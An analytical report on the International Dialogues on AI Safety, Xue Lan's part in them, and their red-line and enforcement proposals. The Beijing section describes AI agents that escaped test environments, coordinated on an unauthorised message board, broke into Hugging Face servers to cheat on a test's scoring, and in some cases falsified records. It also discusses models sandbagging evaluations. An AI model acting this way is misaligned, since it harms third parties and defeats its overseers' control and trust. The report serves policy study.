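# Xue Lan and the International Dialogues on AI Safety: the consensus statements and how they were read abroad

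## What the dialogues are and who Xue Lan is

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of unofficial meetings at which scientists and policy experts, most of them from China, North America and Europe, discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence. These risks include mass-casualty attacks that AI makes easier to carry out, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. At the end of each meeting, participants sign a consensus statement with recommendations that are not binding on any government or company. Five meetings have taken place since October 2023, near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

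Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Many of the other signatories are computer scientists, who are experts on what AI systems do but usually have little part in writing the rules for them. Xue advises the Chinese government, so his signature, unlike a computer scientist's, raises the question of how closely the text reflects the thinking of policymakers in Beijing.

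### Track-two dialogue and the Pugwash precedent

Diplomats call negotiation between governments "track one". Track-two dialogue means talks between experts who do not negotiate for their governments but may have access to them. The participants cannot promise anything, which is a weakness but also makes the talks useful. The other side treats a concession suggested by an official as an offer, while a ministry can ignore the same idea from a professor, disown it or pick it up two years later. Track-two talks can therefore go further than official positions and continue while official relations are bad. But their results matter only if someone takes them to people with authority who have some use for them.

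The IDAIS format includes time for the scientists to present their proposals to policymakers. In Beijing in March 2024, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the participants discussed technical and governance questions and agreed a statement on the first day, then presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. In Venice, a group of policymakers and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, joined on the second day. In Shanghai, the scientists again presented their text to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. IDAIS describes no comparable session with American officials, so by the organisers' own account their direct contact with governments is mostly with Beijing.

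People close to the dialogues often compare them with the Pugwash conferences, named after the village in Nova Scotia where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* makes the comparison explicitly and credits Pugwash with influencing several arms-control agreements, including the partial ban on nuclear tests, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty limiting missile defences and the conventions against biological and chemical weapons. Noema is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, so this is a friendly account. The Beijing signatories drew on the same history, recalling that scientific and governmental coordination had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe".

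Governments negotiated those treaties for their own reasons, and it is hard to say how much the scientists' conversations contributed. States also owned the warheads and could agree to limit them, whereas private companies build most of the leading AI systems. Another difference, mentioned in *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), an account of a television conversation with Xue by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), is that people fully understand what a nuclear weapon does, while much about AI remains unknown. Xue nonetheless suggested setting red lines in technical standards, based on the international norms against nuclear proliferation. In this debate, a red line is a behaviour or capability that no AI system should be allowed to have, whatever its benefits. He seems to think the nuclear case can still guide how rules are written, even where it says little about the dangers of AI.

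### Ditchley Park, October 2023

Four scientists convened the first meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group on AI safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Yao and Zhang were Xue's colleagues at Tsinghua.

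They met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The statement came out on 31 October, which IDAIS gives as the date of the meeting, but according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they met earlier that month. The timing of the release was useful because governments gathered the next day for the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

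In their statement, the participants asked governments to require registration of all models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models. They wanted clear red lines and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one. They put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to satisfy regulators both during training and before release. They also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

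This list was demanding, but the signatories did not specify where the red lines should be. Participants at the Beijing meeting took up that question five months later.

Xue was not among the nineteen people who signed at Ditchley. Four of the nineteen worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang HongJiang of the Beijing Academy of AI. All four came from science and engineering. The signatories with a background in law or government came from outside China. They included Gillian Hadfield, then a law professor in Toronto, and Sana Khareghani, who had run the British government's Office for AI. In Beijing the Chinese side filled this gap with Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Both also signed later in Venice and Shanghai.

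### Who runs the series and who pays

The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit that Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded, organises the dialogues. It began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an American research organisation that gave it a legal and administrative home. By May 2025 it had become independent, as FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), though FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined its board in a personal capacity.

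On the day the Ditchley statement appeared, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) published *International AI safety dialogues*, which gives advice to people who organise such events. They drew the advice from comparable past meetings, the academic literature on track-two diplomacy and their own experience. They judged the dialogues a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but Heide was judging a kind of work he does himself, and IDAIS had held only one meeting at the time.

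FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* states that the Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. The publicly recorded grants come from American philanthropy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and another $150,000 in 2026. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, reports two grants totalling $1,167,513, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended for the Forum's work on AI policy. This larger sum supports the organisation in general, so it can't be used to work out what a meeting costs or what the Chinese partners contributed in Beijing and Shanghai.

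AI companies may not fund the talks, but their people attend. Zhang Peng, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement, as did Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements.

### Xue Lan

Xue trained as an engineer in Changchun, in north-eastern China, then moved to the United States, where he took two master's degrees at Stony Brook and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. He taught at George Washington University before returning to China. From 2000 to 2018 he helped lead Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, eventually as dean. He studies science and technology policy, crisis management and global governance, so he came to AI as one case of the wider problem of how governments should handle technologies and emergencies that they only partly understand.

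In September 2018, Schwarzman Scholars (2018) announced Xue's appointment as dean of Schwarzman College, the Tsinghua home of an international scholarship programme founded by the American financier Stephen Schwarzman. He still holds that post. The Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 interviewed him after the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and *专访薛澜* (2026), published on 20 November, introduces him as dean of the college and head of the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), Tsinghua's centre for research on how countries might govern AI together.

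Xue very probably holds two posts close to the state, though the evidence comes from biographies, which can be out of date. Brookings, the Washington think tank where he is a nonresident senior fellow, lists him as chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance and as a counsellor of the State Council, the country's cabinet. More recently, Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), a biography dated July, lists him as head of the expert committee, and a 2026 conference biography from HKU, the University of Hong Kong, lists him as a counsellor.

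Xue's official posts are advisory. A counsellor can study a question, send recommendations to the leadership and comment on drafts before they become policy. The expert committee, which the Ministry of Science and Technology set up in 2019, can write guidance, and in June of that year it issued eight principles for responsible AI. But the Cyberspace Administration and six other government bodies issued China's binding rules for generative AI services in 2023. Xue cannot make a regulation, commit China to an agreement or oblige a company to open its models to inspection, either through his posts or by signing a consensus statement.

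He can present foreign proposals to officials in terms they recognise and give foreigners some sense of what officials might tolerate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls him "an important external adviser" to the State Council, and his position outside the council matters as much as his importance to it. Carnegie also describes how the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, came about. In that account, it counts Xue, Fu Ying and Andrew Yao among the "policy entrepreneurs" of Chinese AI governance, meaning people who push an idea until some part of the state adopts it. All three signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements.

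Outsiders rarely see this kind of influence, because advisers speak to officials in private and officials seldom reveal whose advice they took. Xue's positions can show that he has a channel to the government, but not what advice he has given through it.

### What tied him to the group before Beijing

Xue had co-written a paper with the convenors before he first signed an IDAIS statement. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" came out as a preprint in October 2023, the same month as the Ditchley meeting. It appeared in *Science* in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, under the title "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". Its co-authors include all four IDAIS convenors (Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin), as well as Hadfield and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who joined the dialogues in Beijing.

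The article also overlaps with the Ditchley statement in substance. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, which is nearly the same as the Ditchley demand. Xue's absence from the 2023 list is therefore weak evidence of disagreement, since he endorsed much the same programme in another document that month. There is no record of whether the convenors invited him to Ditchley.

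A paper with some two dozen authors is a compromise, so each sentence is not necessarily Xue's personal view, but he has not distanced himself from it. In August 2026, 第一财经 described the 2024 appeal in *Science* as a call for a "safety brake" on AI and Xue as one of its signatories.

### The five meetings

| Meeting | Date | Place | Hosts and partners | Theme | Did Xue sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
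| Oxford | October 2023 (statement: 31 October) | Ditchley Park | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Joint action on safety research and regulation | No |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development | Yes |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Emergency preparedness, safety assurance, verification | Yes |
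| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and human control | Yes |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Unconfirmed |

Two entries in the table conflict with other pages. The table uses IDAIS's dates for Venice, but FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) gives 6–8 September, which better fits a three-day meeting. FAR.AI's page on the dialogues tags Xue as a signatory of the Beijing and Venice statements but not the Shanghai one. The tags are out of date, since Hinton and Yao also lack the Shanghai tag and IDAIS's list for that meeting includes all three men.

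The main gap in the record is whether Xue attended the London dialogue and signed its statement. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the full statement in Chinese and English but omits the signatories' names. The report from Yao's institute, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the participants but does not mention Xue. This is weak evidence that he was absent, because both reports come from computing institutes that were publicising their own deans, and Xue belongs to neither.

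## Beijing, March 2024: five red lines

The scientists at Ditchley Park had called for red lines without deciding what they should be. When the group met again in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, it agreed on five. According to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, 24 people signed the text. They included Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Fu Ying and Xue, as well as leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI and British government officials.

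According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented the text on the second day to Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI developer 01.AI. FAR.AI, then still the Safe AI Forum's parent organisation, reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". It did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them had a say in AI policy.

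### What each line forbids

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents the lines as a way for countries to coordinate. The signatories called the list incomplete and promised to extend it at later meetings. Much of each line's meaning depends on the words that narrow it.

The line on autonomous replication or improvement rules out any AI system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers making exact copies and creating new systems of similar or greater ability. Developers may still use AI to build AI if a person both approves and takes part. Requiring assistance as well as approval makes the rule stricter. An engineer who approves a training run in the morning and reads the results at night may not have assisted, and the signatories did not explain how much help is enough.

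The red line on power seeking is that no AI system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence". The rule needs a qualifier like "unduly" because an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human direction, needs some power to be useful. For example, an AI office assistant gains a little power when it asks for and gets access to a shared calendar, but that is no reason to shut it down. However, the word "unduly" leaves it entirely to whoever applies the rule to judge how much power is too much.

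Under the red line on weapons, no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Those conventions also prohibit production and stockpiling, but for nuclear weapons the line mentions only design. To apply the word "substantially", evaluators have to compare what people can do with and without the model. A chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little to what a library offers, but one that finds the mistake in a failed experiment may add a great deal, perhaps more for a beginner than for a trained chemist.

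The red line on cyberattacks applies only to systems that can carry out attacks "autonomously", and only if those attacks lead to "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". It doesn't cover a model that writes malicious code for a criminal who then runs the attack, or a system that breaks into a computer on its own but can do only minor damage.

The red line on deception is that no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross one of the other lines. It does not cover ordinary lies or a single successful trick. This line protects the other four because people find out whether a system is dangerous mainly by testing it. Suppose a model could help someone design a pathogen, but recognises the test and gives poor answers. The evaluators record a safe result and the regulator approves the release, although everyone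 has followed the procedure. If a model could do this reliably, its test results for replication, power seeking, weapons and cyberattacks would all be worthless.

The lines also differ in what evaluators would have to look for. A system crosses the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception if it has the ability, even if it never uses it, and evaluators can test for that ability before release. It crosses the line on power seeking only by acting, so a regulator would have to predict its behaviour or wait until it acts.

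FAR.AI's announcement left out most of the qualifiers, so it described a broader ban than the one the 24 people signed. Its ban on developing systems that can "seek power or deceive their creators" would cover many ordinary models, since a chatbot can easily tell its developer something false.

### How governments would enforce the lines

The signatories wanted governments to start immediately by having developers register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Governments could set these by computing power or by capability, but the text contains no figures. Registration would let governments know about the most advanced AI within their borders and give them some means of stopping the distribution or use of dangerous models. A computing threshold is easy to apply because developers know how much computing power a run will use before it begins, but computing power is only a rough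 guide to danger. Capability is a better guide, but developers learn it for certain only after they have trained the model.

The boldest proposal was to shut countries out of global markets if their regulation failed an international audit. National regulators would adopt requirements that matched a global standard, and the audit would check each country's rules, not individual models, against that standard. Developers who wanted to sell abroad would therefore have a commercial reason to want strict rules at home.

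This pressure works only on companies that need foreign customers. It would have little effect on a system that a company keeps for its own research, or on a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. The United States and China would also have to let outsiders audit their regulation and be willing to shut out each other's products. The signatories called for multilateral institutions with powers of enforcement, but did not specify who would run the audit or what would happen if a large country refused it.

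Like the Ditchley group, the signatories also put the burden of proof on developers, who would now have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the five red lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A test shows only what a model did when tested, while a proof would cover every case within its assumptions. But nobody can prove that a system will never "unduly" increase its power without a precise definition of that word. The signatories partly recognised this problem. They called for methods of measuring the red lines before there was a meaningful risk that systems would cross them, and for more safety research, funded by a third of AI research budgets.

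### The cyberattack line and the Hugging Face break-in (author's own analysis)

A July 2026 break-in shows how the wording applies to a real case. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack in computing environments it had tried to cut off from the internet. AI agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

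The incident meets the condition that the agents acted "autonomously". People had set them hacking tasks and reduced their safeguards for the test, but no person chose Hugging Face as a target or guided the attack. As the San Francisco broadcaster KQED put it, "The models were told to hack", but not to break into another company's servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed", and the company connected the intrusion to its own test only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone there knew whose agents they were, describes an attack that an autonomous AI system ran from end to end. If "autonomously" meant that no person had ever given the system a task, the red line would cover almost nothing, because people give nearly every AI system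 its first instruction.

The word "system" is harder to apply. The signatories wrote about what an AI system should be able to do, but the attackers were hundreds of agents running on more than one model. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones no member could have reached alone, so an evaluator who tested one agent at a time might have concluded that each was below the line. It makes more sense to count the group as the system, since the group did the damage, but then evaluators have to test what agents can do together.

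It is much less clear whether the attack caused "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but had not tampered with its public models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face later said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, but its disclosure does not state what this cost.

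OpenAI used three million hours of processor time to investigate the incident, which its own agents had caused. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports experts' estimates that this time was worth between $4 million and $15 million, though OpenAI may simply have diverted the computing power from other research. The estimate excludes the victim's losses. The signatories also did not specify whose finances matter, although a $7 million loss would ruin a small firm and barely affect a large one.

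The recorded damage alone is not good evidence that the attack was serious enough, but the line concerns what a system is able to do. OpenAI says the agents gained administrator-level control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers and collected credentials for its databases and cloud services. An intruder with that access could have destroyed or leaked a great deal. The harm was probably limited because the agents were looking for clues about a test. Judged by their ability, the models very probably crossed the line.

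It is easier to argue that the power-seeking line was breached, because that doesn't depend on the size of the loss. Agents that take over another company's servers without permission have increased their power "unduly" on any reasonable reading. The deception line probably held. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the agents whose records they examined had falsified some entries. But the trials were small, and the agents meant to fool the automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff. That falls short of consistently misleading a developer about what a model can do.

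The incident also exposes the gap in the market-access proposal. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the threat of losing foreign customers would have done little to constrain it. Registering the training run would at least have told the government that the model existed, but officials would still have needed honest reports of what it did. According to Xinhua, California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. An OpenAI spokesperson called the company's response to the break-in "extensive and transparent" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

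### What Xue said that month

Xue spoke about AI risk at least three times in the two weeks after the Beijing meeting. He gave an interview to the magazine China Newsweek, joined a roundtable with other dialogue participants, and spoke at the China Development Forum, where Chinese officials meet foreign executives and scholars. Concordia AI judged that his remarks and those of his fellow signatory Zhang Hongjiang were probably the strongest either had made in public on AI safety.

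According to Concordia's summary of the interview, Xue argued that international efforts should concentrate on "bottom lines" for safety, where countries have obvious common interests, such as not losing control of AI. He compared these bottom lines to the global rules on civil aviation safety. He thought national governments could deal with the risks of AI's normal use in society.

Xue's comparison with aviation fits the Beijing text. A United Nations agency audits how well countries oversee the safety of their airlines, and a government can keep out airlines from a country whose oversight is poor. The signatories proposed much the same arrangement for AI. Concordia's summary doesn't show whether Xue had this in mind or only meant that some safety rules should be the same everywhere. One difference is that aviation regulators had decades of accidents to learn from, while the signatories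 wanted AI rules in place before the first catastrophe.

Xue's division of labour between global and national rules is compatible with the statement, which deals only with extreme risks. He agreed with it on loss of control and misuse, warning that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) could escape human control and that extremist groups could use AI. He went further by calling for a ban on military uses of AI, which is not among the five red lines.

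Xue was more cautious about what to require of companies. At the forum on 24 March, according to the organisers' official summary, he described five obstacles to governing AI. Technology changes faster than law. Companies do not know what worries the government most, and officials do not understand the technology's risks, so the two sides are sometimes equally ignorant. Preventing misuse of AI costs much more than misusing it. International bodies overlap and sometimes contradict one another, and rivalry between China and the United States makes all of this harder. He proposed joint safety research, flexible regulation, self-regulation by companies, stronger global governance and cooperation with the United States.

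In the summary, Xue does not call for registration, audits or a requirement that developers prove their systems are safe. Self-regulation is much weaker than the burden of proof he had endorsed two weeks earlier. It is also hard to reconcile with his own diagnosis, since companies that do not know what the government fears can hardly regulate themselves to prevent it. Zhang Ya-Qin, who spoke in the same session, recommended red lines and cited the Beijing statement by name. The official summary is short, so Xue may have mentioned red lines too, but if he did, the organisers did not treat them as one of his main points.

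At the roundtable, Xue also supported open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. ChinaTalk's *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* notes that all the panellists had attended the Beijing dialogue. The Ditchley group had wanted governments to register open-source copies of powerful models. The Beijing text does not mention open source, which probably made it easier for Xue and others to sign, but the disagreement remains. A government cannot easily "stem distribution" of a dangerous model, as the signatories wanted, once thousands of people have a copy. Xue repeated at the roundtable that a global system for preventing and controlling risks should come first. That is compatible with open source if developers test a model before they publish it. Zhang Hongjiang came closer to saying this. He favoured open source because outsiders can inspect the models, but wanted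 every future model to pass a safety or security certification.

### What the signatures committed anyone to

Concordia AI found the signatures of Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance notable because neither man had previously expressed much concern about the extreme risks of advanced AI. It also pointed out that the statement is not binding, so signing it did not commit either company to any concrete safety measure.

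Concordia thought the text could still help governments agree on red lines and then write the tests and standards to enforce them. It also suggested that Xue's emphasis on bottom lines might mean Chinese diplomats were open to such ideas, though this was a guess based on his standing, not on anything a diplomat had said. The dialogues themselves were the first to take up enforcement. In Venice that September, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers should have to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines like those from Beijing.

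## Venice, Shanghai and London: how the lines would be enforced, 2024 to 2026

The Beijing signatories had agreed on what AI systems should never do or be able to do, but not on how to detect when a system was approaching those limits. The third meeting, in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, was mainly about this problem. Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi took part remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024).

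The signatories proposed that states make agreements on emergency preparedness, that developers work under a Safety Assurance Framework, and that independent researchers around the world receive funding to study safety and verification. Verification means methods that let one party check another's claims about its AI systems without having to trust it.

### What states and developers would have to do

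Under the preparedness agreements, each state would first set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. These authorities would then write a joint contingency plan for severe incidents. An international body would bring them together and make sure every country had at least model registration, disclosure and "tripwires" in place. The signatories did not define "tripwires", but the official Chinese translation uses 预警触发点 ("early-warning trigger points"), so they probably meant warning signs, agreed in advance, that would set off a response.

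The international body would begin as a coordinator. It could later set standards for verification, and states could punish non-compliance by restricting access to their markets, as the Beijing group had suggested. In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. That is a far bigger demand, because somebody would need the power to stop a company or a country in the middle of a training run, and the signatories did not explain who that would be.

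The Safety Assurance Framework depends on early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing. If a model is above it, the developer has to submit a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to train further or deploy. The threshold comes before the red line so that regulators can act before a dangerous system exists.

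The versions of the statement differ on what a safety case has to achieve. In the text that IDAIS adopted, a safety case is "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe, so the test is whether scientists would agree. The version that Noema printed instead requires developers to demonstrate a low probability of harm "in a transparent, explainable manner", without giving a figure for "low". The Chinese translation sometimes calls the safety case a 安全报告, or safety report, although a report can list test results without explaining, as a safety case must, why they justify releasing the model.

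### An imaginary model under the Venice rules

The numbers in this example are invented because the signatories gave none. Suppose a company wants to train a model for drug research. It registers the model with its national authority before training starts. During training it regularly tests for dangerous capabilities, and outside auditors get enough access to its staff, systems and records to check the results. At first the model does worse than a good student on questions about viruses, and limited testing is enough.

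Halfway through training, the model begins to find the mistakes in failed virology experiments about as well as a specialist. The authority has chosen this as its early-warning threshold for the red line on weapons, so the company now has to make a safety case, even though the model may still be no use to anyone who wants to build a weapon. The authority may also forbid further training until independent experts approve it. The signatories were less firm about this last step, writing that states "should" require testing and audits but only that they "could" require expert approval.

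The company argues that it will sell only to verified laboratories and that a filter will block dangerous requests. Its testers made 3,000 attempts to get past the filter, and all failed. If those attempts were independent of one another and typical of real attacks, the experts can be about 95 per cent confident that the filter fails less than once in 1,000 requests. Even at a failure rate of one in 1,000, an attacker who can send 1,000 requests has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. If the company closes an account after ten suspicious requests, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. The safety case therefore depends on closing accounts as much as on the filter.

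The experts would also ask whether the testers were as skilled as a real attacker, and whether someone could steal the model's weights, which would make the filter useless. The signatories also wanted safety cases for sufficiently advanced systems to cover the developer's incentives and lines of accountability. For example, if the employees who close suspicious accounts earn a bonus on sales, the 1 per cent figure is probably too optimistic.

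The experts approve the safety case and the company releases the model. Automated tests keep assessing its behaviour, incidents go into a central database, and the company reports where customers use the model in critical systems. Other automated checks verify that the safety case's assumptions still hold. A year later a customer connects the model to laboratory robots, which the company had assumed nobody would do. One of these checks detects the connection and shuts the model down.

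This last safeguard fails if the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then run a copy without the checks. Xue had spoken in favor of open-source AI six months earlier. The Venice signatories neither exempted open models nor explained how they would be monitored, so he could sign without giving up that position.

### Checking a rival's claims

In the example, the national authority can inspect the company, but a foreign government can't and may not believe either of them. The signatories wanted research into methods that would let states check a developer's test results and whether it had put its promised safeguards in place. Later, the same methods might let states check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signatories mentioned independent audits, software that records what developers do, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

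These methods would have to protect secrets. An inspector might, for instance, run an agreed test on a sealed computer and take away only the score, without seeing the model's weights. The signatories pointed out that trusted verification had allowed states to commit to agreements during earlier periods of tension. But they were asking for money to develop such methods for AI, so no government could have relied on these methods to enforce a treaty in 2024.

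They also asked governments to "carve out" AI safety as a field in which scientists and engineers from rival countries cooperate, regardless of competition over capabilities. American and Chinese companies could still compete to build the best model while scientists from both countries worked together on detecting whether a model is deceiving its developers.

Safety research and capability research overlap, which complicates the carve-out. A good test of how well a model breaks into computers also helps its developer improve that ability. Verification through chips involves hardware that the United States restricts China from buying. The carve-out is probably more realistic for research on deception, where neither side gains much from secrecy, than for tests of cyberattack skills.

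*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes Zhang Ya-Qin as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. Zhang is one of the convenors and gave no example, so his remark does not show that the statements influenced governments.

### A third, or "a significant fraction"

The signatories at Ditchley and in Beijing had asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. The Venice group's request is less clear because the published versions of its statement differ. In Noema's version, the new funds for safety and verification should eventually reach "a third of AI research and development". In IDAIS's archived version, they should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. Tsinghua AIR's English copy has the same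 wording as IDAIS's, and the official Chinese translation has "an important proportion" (重要比例), also without a number.

If the world spent $300 billion a year on AI research and development, a third would be $100 billion. Governments and companies that contributed only $10 billion could still call it a significant fraction, and nobody could show that they had broken their word.

The Venice group also wanted the money to go to independent research, whereas under the earlier target a company could partly comply by relabelling work it already did. The statement's summary lists only governments and philanthropists as funders, to keep the research independent, but the detailed section adds corporations.

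### Shanghai, July 2025: evidence from existing systems

The group met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 to discuss deception by AI systems. Xue attended and signed the statement. The signatories said that some systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts", and according to IDAIS they supported this with several examples and case studies.

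"Propensity" is the stronger half of the claim. A model has the capability to deceive if it can do so when told to, and the propensity if it tends to do so unasked. Researchers usually test for propensity by putting a model in an artificial situation where its task conflicts with its developer's wishes. These experiments can show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often it would in ordinary use. The Hugging Face break-in a year later was a case with a real victim.

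Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points to this claim as the main change from the earlier statements, which had described the risks as largely in the future. The signatories thought that some systems already resisted control, but they still treated an actual escape as a future risk, warning in the same text of growing evidence that "advanced future AI systems may deceive humans and escape our control". They did not claim that any system had crossed the Beijing red line on deception, which covers only consistent deception.

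Concordia also saw a growing consensus among leading Chinese and international experts on how severe the extreme risks are. This is a participant's judgement, since Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement. The list of signatories does show some breadth. Besides Xue, Fu Ying and the computer scientists, it includes Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in the United States and advised Elon Musk's company xAI.

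The first of the group's three demands was safety assurance from developers. This would include rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. The group had made a similar demand in Venice.

The second was a set of globally verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. These lines would cover actions that AI must never take, whereas several of the Beijing lines ruled out abilities. An action is easier to define than an ability, and easier to prove afterwards. But, as with the Beijing line on power seeking, a regulator may have to wait until a system acts, and a deceptive system could behave well while someone is watching.

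That weakness helps explain the third demand, for research into AI that is "safe by design". Developers now mostly train a capable model and then try to correct its behaviour. The signatories wanted systems that are safe from the start, so that people could rely less on tests that a model might learn to fool. As with verification, they were asking for research on something that did not yet exist.

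Some of the measures proposed in Venice were appearing in China on a voluntary basis. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the dialogue, published a risk framework with Concordia AI at about the same time. The framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and strategic deception, and an accompanying report evaluates 18 large models against them. At the World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai the day after the dialogue, CnAISDA presented an updated set of safety commitments signed by 22 companies. The companies promised to assess high-risk misuse and prevent risks in "frontier fields", but the commitments do not define those risks or require an independent expert to approve a model before its release.

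### London, April 2026: attacks by people using AI

At the fifth meeting, in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, the group turned from the risk of AI systems acting on their own to the risk of criminals, terrorists and lone individuals misusing them. In the statement, which Tsinghua AIR reproduces, the signatories forecast that within a year non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some cyberattack capabilities that had previously belonged to states. They thought some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. In two years, the best models had gone from well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting, but as of mid-2025 they could help non-experts with only some steps of the laboratory work. The Hugging Face break-in three months after the meeting was not misuse of this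 kind, since no malicious person directed it. The signatories had mentioned loss of control only as one of the broader risks ahead.

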